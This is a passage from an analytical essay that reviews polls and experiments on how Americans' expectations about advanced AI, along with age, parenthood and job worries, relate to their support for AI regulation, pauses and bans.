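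In a 2025 poll by Bryson Gillette, the relationship between knowledge of AI and expectations about it depended on how knowledge was measured. Adults who scored high on a test of what current AI can do were more likely than low scorers to expect superhuman AI to be developed (77% against 54%), and they wanted stronger regulation. Adults who described themselves as advanced or expert were less likely than average to expect it (59% against 67%), and nearly half of them supported unrestricted development. In both groups, expecting superhuman AI went together with wanting regulation, but knowledge, confidence and jobs in the technology industry could explain that even if the forecasts had no effect. The comparison also covers only whether people expect superhuman AI, not when they expect it.

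Elsey and Moss provide the most direct evidence on expected danger within a stated period. People who thought extinction from AI within fifty years was more likely were also more likely to support a pause, even after adjustment for their demographics and other attitudes to AI. The link between this belief and support for a federal regulator was too uncertain to rely on. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever surpass human intelligence, yet more of them supported a pause, so expecting powerful AI evidently does not explain the difference between men and women on this issue.

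In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Even if all of the 49% were supporters, the other 24 points must have come from the 51% who expected superhuman AI later, never, or at no date they could name. At least 47% of that group therefore supported heavy regulation. People don't have to expect superhuman AI soon to want AI regulated, though expecting it soon might still increase support, particularly for a pause or a ban.

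### What changed between 2021 and 2026

If people want more regulation when they think advanced AI is near, one might expect demand for it to have grown as expected dates moved closer. Comparing polls from different years is a poor way to test this, because pollsters keep changing their questions. In April 2023, for example, Elsey and Moss found 51% in favour of a pause with a question that mentioned technology leaders on both sides, whereas YouGov had found between 58% and 61%. A few months later, the AIMS supplement repeated YouGov's question and found 69%. The 64% who wanted a pause in 2025 is therefore 13 points above Elsey and Moss's figure but five below the AIMS figure.

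Expected dates are just as difficult to compare. In 2023, the median AIMS respondent who expected superintelligence thought it was five years away (2028). In 2025, about half of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years (by 2030). Taken at face value, the expected wait stayed the same despite two years of rapid progress. Some people may say "five years" to mean "fairly soon" rather than as a forecast. But the surveys also differed in method, since the 2025 survey defined its terms and counted everyone, while AIMS left its terms undefined and counted only those who expected superintelligence.

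Asking the same question in several surveys is more informative. The share of AIMS respondents who believed that current AI was sentient barely changed from 2021 to 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* reports that more Americans came to see AI as a risk to their quality of life instead of a benefit between 2020 and 2026. Gallup (2026) and Quinnipiac have tracked whether people think AI does more harm than good, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers views on regulation in two surveys four months apart.

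| Question, with wording held constant | Results |
|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% in February–March 2026, 68% in June–July 2026 |
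| Size of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale up to 10 (Forecasting Research Institute, public sample) | 7.18 in mid-2025, 7.25 in spring 2026 |

None of these series includes a question about when AGI will arrive, and only Annenberg's includes one about regulation. Its three-point rise could be chance. More than 90% of the people in the second survey had also taken part in the first, and their own answers moved by a similar amount. Between the two surveys, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a large change in opinion.

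In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Many of them had presumably come to expect advanced AI sooner.

Even if expected dates had moved steadily closer since 2021 and support for bans had risen alongside them, AI itself would be the obvious common cause. Over those years it went from a specialist technology to something most Americans use, and it brought fraud, job losses and data centres. Any of these could make people want regulation, regardless of when they expected AGI. The meaning of the questions also changed while their wording stayed the same. A person asked about "AI" might have thought of a voice assistant in 2021, but of an agent that could break into a company's network by 2026.

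When a series has only two or three surveys, the conclusion can also depend on the starting year. Gallup's figures fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, while AI became far more capable, and then rose by eight points in one year. Progress in AI would seem to reassure the public if we looked only at the first period, and to alarm them if we looked only at the second.

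## Whom people expect AI to harm, and how age matters

Americans are more likely to think that AI may harm future generations than that it may harm them personally. The AIMS survey shows this well because it repeats one statement with three possible victims: "me personally", people in the USA, and future generations. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports how many people agreed with each version in 2021 and 2023, with about 1,200 respondents each time.

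| AI may harm | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% | +5.5 points |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% | +5.9 points |
| "Me personally" | 50.7% | 58.7% | +8.0 points |
| Gap between future generations and self | 18.5 points | 16.0 points | −2.5 points |

The share expecting personal harm rose fastest, by eight points, so the gap narrowed by 2.5 points. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and people may have begun to see AI as a danger to those already alive. With samples of this size, the change in the gap could easily be chance, but the rise in expected personal harm is much less likely to be. By 2023 most people with an opinion agreed that AI might harm them, so a campaign that tells them this would repeat what they already believe.

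Climate polls show a similar gap between the harm people expect for future generations and for themselves. In *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,068 Americans, 68% thought global warming would do at least moderate harm to future generations, 58% to people in the United States, 49% to their family and 45% to themselves. That 23-point gap between future generations and self is seven points larger than the AIMS gap in 2023. A Verasight poll from the previous month found a smaller gap of roughly 15 points, with 51% expecting personal harm (*Half of Americans expect personal harm from climate change*, 2026) and about 65% expecting harm to later generations (*Nearly half of Americans say climate change will harm future generations*, 2026).

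The gap also depends on how severe harm must be to count. If only "a great deal" of harm counts, Verasight's figures are 46% for future generations and 18% for oneself, and the gap almost doubles to 29 points. Similarly, YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world than to them personally* reports that only 16% expect a large amount of personal harm in the next 50 years. Many people expect climate change to hurt them somewhat but to hurt others more. The AIMS statement is only that AI "may" be harmful, so someone worried about a stolen password could agree with it. Agreement therefore can't show whether people also expect the worst harm from AI to fall on later generations.

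### Support for regulation by age

Older voters wanted stricter rules than younger voters in two recent polls, a June survey of likely voters reported in AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) and a May survey of registered voters by Fox News (2026). But the Annenberg Public Policy Center and the Quinnipiac University Poll found little difference by age when they asked adults in general whether the government was doing enough.

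| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Youngest group | Older group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Required safety review, not voluntary | 50% (18–34) | 74% (65+) |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban, not an absence of regulation | 64% (18–34) | 74% (65+) |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban, not mandatory standards | 24% (18–34) | 21% (65+) |
| Fox News, May | Regulating AI is extremely or very urgent | 69% (under 30) | 84% (65+) |
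| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little | 70% (18–29) | 73% (65+) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little | 74% (18–29) | 70% (65+) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Government is not doing enough | 78% (born 1997–2008) | 74% (born 1946–1964) |

A different age group came out ahead in each of the two Annenberg surveys. Each age group had only 200 to 500 people, so differences of this size mean little. But a dip in the middle age groups does recur. In both surveys, people aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to say the government had done too little (57% and then 64%). In the AI Policy Institute's poll, those aged 35 to 49 were the least supportive of a ban when the alternative was no regulation (53%).

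The wording probably explains part of the disagreement between the polls. People who want light rules and think there are none will say that the government has done too little, and so will people who want superintelligence banned. Pollsters can distinguish the two groups by asking about urgency, or about required and voluntary review. Careless answers may also contribute to the disagreement. In the AI Policy Institute's online poll, 13% of voters under 35 opposed a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, against 2% of those 65 and over. Some of that 13% may have clicked without reading, although the pollsters weighted respondents by whether they passed attention checks. Careless clicking can't account for the Fox result, because interviewers spoke to about three-quarters of the Fox sample by telephone.

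Older voters were no more supportive of a ban than younger voters when the alternative was mandatory standards. Their extra caution seems to be a preference for binding rules over voluntary rules or no rules, but not for the strictest option.

One poll found the opposite pattern. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favour careful development, though majorities of both groups did. The alternative was rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and older voters seem to care more about that rivalry. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 87% of those 65 and over put keeping AI from America's enemies ahead of developers' freedom to innovate, compared with 54% of those under 35. When asked only about pace, older people are more critical. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*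 reports that 79% of people 65 and over thought AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group.

China is not a complete explanation, however. After mentioning foreign competitors, the AI Policy Institute also asked voters to choose between safety review and helping American companies develop AI quickly. Older voters chose safety review more often than younger voters (78% against 55%). Perhaps older voters will accept testing in a race with China but dislike the idea of going slower.

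In the Quinnipiac table, only 55% of the oldest Americans, those born between 1928 and 1945, said the government was not doing enough. But 36% of this group gave no answer, compared with 8% of the youngest adults. Among people who did answer, 86% of both groups wanted more regulation. The oldest group may therefore have been less certain rather than less cautious, although nobody knows how those who gave no answer would have responded if pressed.

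### Parents and other adults

In National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026), eight in ten parents said that Congress must pass meaningful protections for children. The National Parents Union campaigns for such protections and surveyed only parents, so its poll can't show that having children makes people more cautious. A majority of that size isn't unusual either, as the Quinnipiac University Poll found at least as much support for independent safety standards among adults in general.

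Balara found that mothers were more likely than fathers to favour a slower pace. Women in general were also more likely than men to favour one, so the difference between mothers and fathers may only reflect this wider gender gap.

In comparisons with other adults, parents are more positive about AI, contrary to the campaigners' hopes. YouGov's *Parents of children under 18 are more likely to say parents should let their children use AI tools* (2026) reports that 44% of these parents expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 27% of other adults. More of them also had a great deal of trust in AI to make unbiased decisions (17% against 6%) and ethical ones (12% against 4%). Bullock and colleagues found that people who trust AI more tend to be less supportive of slowing it down, so parents could be less favourable to precaution than other adults.

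Parenthood may not be the cause, though. Most parents of young children are between 30 and 49, the age group that uses AI most and, in the Annenberg surveys, is least likely to want more regulation. A fair test would compare parents with childless people of the same age and sex, and ask both groups about a particular policy.

Parents can also be hopeful for themselves and afraid for their children. More than half of the parents surveyed by Common Sense Media, a non-profit focused on children and technology, worried that AI would make it harder for their children to find jobs. People don't need to be parents to worry about the young. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 66% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm children's safety online, compared with 60% of those aged 30 to 49 and 57% of those 65 and over.

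### Expected harm by age

Worry about AI has grown fastest among the young. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of each age group who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
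| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found the same change with a different question. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Younger people are also more pessimistic about AI's impact over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026). In February, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society and 37% expected it to be bad for them personally, compared with 35% and 28% of those 65 and over. In every age group, more people expected AI to be bad for society than for them personally, as in the AIMS survey.

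Much of the age difference in expected harm comes from people who were unsure. Of those 65 and over, 29% did not know how AI would affect them personally, compared with 12% of adults under 30. Excluding unsure respondents shrinks the gap in expected personal harm from nine points to about three, and the gap for society from 13 points to eight.

Polls on job loss conflict more sharply. Pew asked about the next 20 years and Gallup about the next ten, while Quinnipiac and CBS News (2026) did not specify a period.

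| Poll | Youngest adults expecting fewer jobs | Older adults expecting fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | 61% (18–29) | 58% (65+) |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 73% (18–29) | 63% (65+) |
| Gallup, 2025 | 62% (18–29) | 75% (45–59) |
| Gallup, 2026 | 75% (18–29) | 84% (45–59) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 81% (born 1997–2008) | 66% (born 1946–1964) |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 57% (under 30) | 66% (65+) |

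Young adults were the most pessimistic age group about jobs in the Quinnipiac poll but the least pessimistic in the CBS poll two months later. The two polls had similar results for older people, so only the gap among young adults needs explaining. The age bands are too similar to explain it, since people born between 1997 and 2008 were about 18 to 29 in 2026. CBS did not offer "not sure" as an option, but only 3% of Quinnipiac's youngest group gave no opinion, which is too few to account for a 24-point difference. Chance would also rarely produce a gap that large.

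CBS News suggests that young people foresee fewer losses because they are more familiar with AI. But the youngest adults in the Quinnipiac poll were also the most likely to say they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and they were the most pessimistic.

A more likely explanation is that the two polls reached different kinds of young people. Quinnipiac's interviewers called random telephone numbers, while YouGov surveyed members of an online panel for CBS. In the CBS poll, 21% of adults under 30 expected AI to increase the number of jobs, compared with 4% in Quinnipiac's poll and 5% in Gallup's. CBS's young respondents were also more likely than older ones to think government policy would "certainly" make sure that AI is used appropriately (13%, compared with 3% to 5% of the older groups). They may have been technology enthusiasts, or some may have picked answers at random.

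Online samples can differ from the public in ways that ordinary weighting does not correct. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared responses to the 2024 AIMS survey from a census-balanced sample and from users of the research website Prolific. Prolific users saw less risk in AI even after adjustment for demographic differences, and fewer of them supported a ban on sentient AI (57%, compared with 66% of the census-balanced sample). YouGov recruits and weights its panel differently, so this finding does not establish that its sample is biased in the same way.

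Pew's and Gallup's figures for the young, 73% and 75%, are closer to Quinnipiac's than to CBS's. Pew also found that people aged 30 to 64 were just as pessimistic as the young. Together, the polls suggest that young adults are about as likely as the middle-aged to expect fewer jobs, and somewhat more likely than retired people.

### Age, birth cohort and current events

If older voters are more cautious about AI, it may be because people become more cautious as they age (an age effect). Today's 25-year-olds would then eventually want stricter rules. Or people born before about 1960 may have been more cautious all their lives (a cohort effect), and their views will disappear from the electorate as they die. Recent events might also have alarmed older people more than younger ones (a period effect), and that difference could fade in a year.

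A single survey can't separate age from cohort, since everyone who was 70 in 2026 was born in about 1956. Nobody in the survey is 70 but born in 1996. Repeating the survey does not fully solve the problem. An analyst might model support as:

support = a × age + b × birth year + c × survey year

Age plus birth year equals survey year, to within a year. An analyst can therefore add one to the coefficients on age and birth year, subtract one from the coefficient on survey year, and get the same predictions. The data are equally consistent with a strong effect of ageing and with no effect. To choose between them, the analyst has to make an assumption from outside the data, such as that people's views do not change with age alone.

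The problem is less serious over short periods, because few people move between age groups. Gallup's under-30 group covers twelve years of age, so younger people replace about a twelfth of its members each year. Even if everyone who left had thought AI mostly beneficial and every newcomer thought it mostly harmful, the share of the group who think it mostly harmful could rise by only about eight points. It rose by 11 between 2025 and 2026, so unless the extra points are sampling error, some young people must have changed their minds.

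Opposition to local data centres rose in every age group between two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, and most of the same people answered both. It rose from 58% to 70% among adults under 30, from 41% to 57% among those 65 and over, and by eight and 13 points in the groups between. Neither ageing nor birth year can explain these increases, so something that happened in the spring of 2026 affected every generation. However, opposition to a nearby data centre may have more to do with electricity bills than with AI safety.

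Pew's figures also suggest that age gaps in worry are not very stable. The share of people who were worried was higher among those 65 and over than among those under 30 by 12 points in 2021, 19 in 2023 and four in 2026. Relying on the 2023 survey alone could therefore overstate how much concern about AI rises with age.

The generations also differ in how much they use AI. In the summer Annenberg survey, 46% of people aged 30 to 49 had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, compared with 21% of those 65 and over. Heavy users were less likely than others to say the government had done too little (63% against about 70%). If use alone mattered, the younger group would be about two points less favourable to regulation than the older one, but the actual gap was six points. Use also does not explain the views of adults under 30, who use AI more than people over 50 do but were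 the most likely of all age groups to expect it to harm the country.

Young adults may not share one view of AI's risks. When Research!America asked people whether AI was more of a risk or a benefit to their own lives, 60% of those aged 18 to 24 chose risk, compared with 37% of those aged 25 to 34. Many people in the older group have established careers, while many in the younger group are looking for a first job. Polls that combine the two groups, as the AI Policy Institute does with its 18-to-34 band, cannot show this difference.

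### How well self-interest fits

If people judged AI only by the danger to themselves, the young should be at least as cautious as the old, whether they expect a catastrophe in 2030 or in 2060, because they have more years to lose. The surveys of all adults are compatible with this, since they show little difference by age, but in the polls of voters the oldest people were the most in favour of binding rules.

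Hopes for medicine do not seem to make older people less cautious either. In the spring Annenberg survey, 63% of those 65 and over expected AI to be good for medical research, compared with 43% of adults under 30. Yet older voters were the most favourable to a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation, even though self-interest would give those hoping for new treatments a reason to oppose delay. They may not expect the treatments to reach them in time. Only 17% of those 65 and over told Pew Research Center that AI would be good for them personally, the lowest share of any age group.

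Jobs are a more direct test because the threat to employment differs so much with age. The spring Annenberg survey covered both people's worry about their own work and their views on regulation.

| Age | Worried about losing their job or hours to AI | Say the government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
| 65+ | 8% | 73% |

The age group most worried about its own work was the least likely to want more regulation. People 65 and over had the least to fear, since nearly three-quarters of them were not working, yet they were the most likely to want it. These are averages for four age groups, so within each group, people who fear for their jobs may still want more regulation than people who don't. Those workers may also prefer retraining or income support. But fear of losing one's own job does not explain why so many retired people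 want AI regulated.

Older people's support for AI precaution could come from concern for grandchildren, or from a general belief that governments should check dangerous products before companies sell them. The polls do not separate these motives, since none compares older people who have grandchildren with those who don't. The self-interest theory depends most on when dangerous AI would arrive, but none of the policy questions specifies this. The results therefore group a 75-year-old who expects it in 2030 with one who expects it long after her death.

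## An experiment that changed the arrival date of AI

Polls that don't mention when advanced AI might arrive cannot show whether an earlier date would change people's minds. The political scientists Menon and Zhang varied the date in an experiment in March 2024. Their article in *The Journal of Politics* comes closer than any other published study to testing whether people want government action once they think advanced AI is near. However, the dates were for job loss, and most of the policies dealt with unemployment.

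### The texts and the questions

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,440 participants, who either read a text that dated job loss from transformative AI to 2026, 2030 or 2060, or were in a control group that received no date. In each text, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses.

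Participants then estimated when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about job loss. They also gave their views on a basic income, retraining, limits on automation and more money for AI research. Limits on automation are the closest of these policies to precaution, while research funding could make AI either safer or more powerful.

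The difference between readers of either text and the control group combines the effect of the date with the effect of reading about AI and job loss at all. The difference between readers of the 2026 text and readers of the 2060 text comes closer to isolating the effect of the date. A campaigner deciding whether to add "by 2030" to a warning needs the second comparison, because the warning might work just as well without a date.

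### More worry, but no more support for policies

Shorter timelines did not generally increase concern about job loss, nor did they increase support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the readers of all three texts and compared them with the control group, they found that reading one of the texts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change policy preferences.

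Taken individually, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. Campaigners would expect the opposite, since 2060 was the most distant date.

The university's release also says shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. That conflicts with the article's abstract and with a later passage in the release, which says people who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date. The abstract is the better source because it is the researchers' own summary.

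### What the null result can rule out

A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant effect, which is weaker than finding that there was none. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. For two groups of *n* people each, measured in standard deviations, it is:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

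The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. The 0.84 adds enough margin to detect a true effect 80% of the time (80% power). Four equal groups would have about 610 people each, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.057, or about 0.16 standard deviations. On a yes/no question that divides people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so this minimum is about eight points.

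| Comparison | Minimum detectable effect | On an evenly split yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| One text with the control group, or one date with another | 0.16 standard deviations | 8 points |
| All three texts together with the control group | 0.13 standard deviations | 6.5 points |
| The effect of a text on the older half of the sample with its effect on the younger half | 0.32 standard deviations | 16 points |

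Menon and Zhang therefore provide good evidence against large effects. If moving AI's arrival date from 2060 to 2026 had raised support for retraining from 50% to 60%, a study of this size would have detected the change more than nine times in ten. It would have missed a four-point rise about seven times in ten, although four points could decide a close vote. Even an estimate of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval extending almost six points in either direction. To detect a three-point change reliably, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group.

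The same arithmetic helps explain the odd result for 2060. With groups of this size, one text must raise worry by about 0.11 standard deviations to reach significance, but the average effect of all three texts needs to be only about 0.09. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 and each of the others by 0.09. Only the 2060 text would be significant alone, and the pooled result would be significant too. But the 0.04 difference between the 2060 text and the others could easily be chance. The reported pattern could therefore arise even if a distant date is no more worrying than a near one.

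The study is also too small to be a good test of whether an earlier date affects older people most. A researcher who split the sample into two equal age groups would usually detect a difference in the date's effect between them only if it was at least about 16 points.

### Other warnings about automation

The result resembles Zhang's earlier work, published in 2022 as "No Rage Against the Machines". In three experiments, telling people about the threat of automation neither reduced their opposition to globalisation nor increased their support for preparing workers for future disruption, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater danger to jobs.

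Zhang and Allan Dafoe also varied the time frame in an earlier survey, described in GovAI's *Trend across time*. They asked groups of Americans whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated in the next 10, 20 or 50 years, or without specifying a period. Agreement seemed to rise slightly with longer periods, but the differences were not significant. One possible reason for the rise is that people expected disruption at first and recovery later. About a quarter of each group answered "don't know", so many may have had no firm view that a different time frame could change.

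Other researchers have changed policy preferences by telling workers about their own risk. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) asked 4,284 Americans who were working or looking for work how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Half of them then saw the average estimate for their occupation, which came from similar workers in a 2020 survey. This figure was bad news for people who had guessed lower and good news for people who had guessed higher.

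People who received worse news wanted a higher income tax and a larger basic income. Those who saw a risk 50 to 100 points above their own estimate raised their preferred tax rate by four percentage points and more than doubled their preferred basic income. Bad news also increased support for government-funded retraining, but not people's own willingness to retrain. It made them less likely to want to vote in the next presidential election, which suggests that fear of AI may not bring supporters to the polls.

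Golin and Rauh's results also help show how far a correlation overstates the effect of fear. In the control group, workers who were certain of losing their jobs wanted a tax rate of about 33%, compared with less than 15% among those who saw no danger. If fear caused that whole difference, a surprise of 50 to 100 points should have raised the preferred rate by at least nine points, and perhaps 18, but it rose by four. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because workers only partly believed the new figure.

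A general warning can also raise support for intervention, though the effect may be too modest for a small study to detect. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late 2024 in which 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy saw one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points.

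An experiment with 610 people per group would detect an effect of that size only about two times in three, so Menon and Zhang could have missed one. However, the politician's statement included an argument for action and a promise, so it was probably more persuasive than a date alone.

The extra demand for intervention also did not turn into clear support for particular measures. All three statements, including the one that praised AI, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly and by similar amounts, so bringing up the subject may have been enough to raise it. Although 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about automation and AI, only about 3% signed one on Change.org.

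### Did people reject the early dates?

Menon and Zhang suggest that a prediction for 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. They did not test this directly, but it is plausible. Participants who read in March 2024 that AI would cause job loss in 2026 were less than three years from that date, and many could see no sign of such losses in their own workplaces.

People can also expect powerful AI soon without expecting it to take over their own work. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 39% of American adults thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of workers thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A reader with similar expectations in 2024 might have accepted that transformative AI was coming in 2030 and still rejected the forecast of job loss.

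Disbelief cannot explain the whole result, though. If people believed the 2060 date enough to worry about it, that worry could have led them to favour retraining or limits on automation, but it did not.

The 2060 date was also a strange reason to worry about one's own career. Anyone over about 31 in March 2024 would be past 67 by 2060. In the 2023 AIMS survey, people who expected human-level AI typically thought it was about five years away, so 2060 may have been later than many readers had feared. The worry may have come less from the date than from reading that experts expected AI to replace teachers and nurses.

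### Were people's views already fixed?

The researchers describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". People who read about rapid AI development predicted that automation would come only somewhat sooner.

But an average can hide changes in opposite directions. The 2060 text might reassure someone who had expected mass job loss in 2028 and alarm someone who had expected it in 2100. Participants gave their own dates only after reading, so their answers do not show whether the text's date was earlier or later than they had expected. Golin and Rauh avoided this problem by asking people for their estimates first.

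Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that a majority of people in the United States and Germany saw digital technology as a major threat to employment, while a quarter feared for their own prospects. Scientific information about the likely effects on jobs reduced these concerns, though people's responses depended on their prior beliefs.

A date alone may give people too little reason to reconsider. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that even experts disagree about those effects mainly because they differ over what highly capable systems would do to the economy, rather than how soon they will arrive. A voter who thinks new jobs always replace old ones can accept any arrival date without becoming more worried.

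### Was support already too high to rise?

In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, 64% of the control group already wanted intervention, and the pessimistic statement still increased that share. A warning about jobs can therefore add support for a policy that most people already want, though no message can add much when nearly everyone wants it.

An experiment on safety rules would have less room to find an effect, because 86% of Americans already favour independent safety standards and even a perfect message could add only 14 points. Questions that pose a harder choice leave more room for change. The AI Policy Institute paired most of its policy options with the strongest objection to each, and only 21% of voters preferred a temporary ban to mandatory standards. An early arrival date could change many people's answers to that question while barely affecting support for independent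 standards.

### Does worry lead people to want a policy?

The pooled texts raised concern without raising support for policies, but the experiment was too small to establish that worry doesn't lead people to want government action. In the AIMS data, people whose perceived risk from AI was one standard deviation higher were about 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI. Suppose the same were true of worry about jobs, and that worry caused all of the difference. A 0.13 standard deviation increase in worry from the texts would then raise support by only about 0.06 standard deviations, less than half the smallest effect the pooled comparison could usually detect.

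Worry may also increase support for some policies but not others. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that people who were concerned about technology supported slowing it down, but found little sign that concern increased demand for policies that compensate workers. Battiston and colleagues describe a similar result from Anelli and others (2025), who showed workers videos of AI performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

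This is more encouraging for advocates of precaution than for advocates of a basic income. But Menon and Zhang asked about limits on automation, and earlier arrival dates did not increase support for those limits either. People may be more convinced by watching a machine do their own work than by reading a prediction of when it will be able to do it.

Two recent experiments on other topics show how much the effect of nearness can vary. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story with an AI system about their own lives after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. The table compares them with people who used the same system to write about something unrelated.

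| Subject | How close the risk felt | Support for policies to address it |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | +0.80 standard deviations | +0.10 standard deviations, not significant |
| Satellite cybersecurity | +0.90 standard deviations | +0.67 standard deviations |

The stories made both risks feel much closer, but clearly changed policy attitudes only for satellites. The two experiments used different attitude questions, which may explain part of the difference. For science funding, in a statistical model based on the association between closeness and attitudes, closeness accounted for an increase of 0.33 standard deviations, more than three times the total effect. As with the climate letters to parents, the association may exaggerate how much feeling closer to a risk changes people's views.

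The story raised support by 0.21 standard deviations among people who knew little about science funding, but had almost no effect on the rest. A story about AI might also work best on people who have thought least about it. Six minutes of writing about one's own life can leave policy attitudes almost unchanged, so it is not surprising that changing the year in a short text also had little effect.

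### Jobs, catastrophe and safety rules

Menon and Zhang did not ask about mandatory testing, a pause or a ban on superintelligence, and their texts did not warn of a catastrophe. Their null result therefore gives little direct evidence about whether an early date would increase support for AI safety regulation.

The two dangers also give people different reasons to care about the date. A worker who expects to retire before 2060 can ignore job loss in that year, but not a catastrophe that could kill her in retirement. Voters can wait to see how many jobs disappear, since governments can compensate the unemployed afterwards, but nobody can undo an extinction. But many people find job loss easier to imagine than extinction. If an early date does not make them want action on job loss, it may be even less likely to make them want action on a danger that sounds like science fiction.

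The survey is also more than two and a half years old, a long time in the development of AI. By early 2026, 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. An early date might seem more believable to these workers than it did to readers in 2024, or it might not make them any more worried than they already were.

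### The experiment nobody has published

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly varied the arrival date of AGI or superintelligence and then measured support for safety regulation. Several recent studies do only one of these. For example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures how risky and unpredictable people consider AI and whether they think it requires regulation, but it varies the policies rather than the arrival date.

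Two registered trials include AI regulation among their outcomes, but neither varies when AI will arrive. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show each of 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated topic. With about 500 people per video, the trial would usually miss effects smaller than about 0.18 standard deviations. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to recruit up to 4,000 online workers and freelancers, mainly in low- and middle-income countries. Their six texts cover practical AI skills, job losses, job opportunities, algorithmic bias, privacy and competition between countries.

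A third trial, *Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026), is registered as a study of how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning. The researchers are withholding the design until the study is complete so that participants cannot find out what it tests. They may well vary how fast people expect AI to advance, which would test timing more closely, but the title suggests that they will probably measure what people choose to learn rather than which laws they want.

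## Tests of messages about jobs, children and extinction

Campaign messages usually differ in much more than when the harm would occur. One poster might show a worker losing her job to AI, and another a world without people. Several organisations have compared whole messages like these, and warnings about everyday harm have usually done better than warnings about extinction. Doing better can mean that people prefer a message, that it changes their support for a policy, or that it leads them to act.

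### Choosing the best and worst of four messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public with AI risk, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 American adults from online panels compared 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

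The researchers used a best-and-worst method known as MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and respondents chose the most compelling and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times on average. The simplest way to score the answers is:

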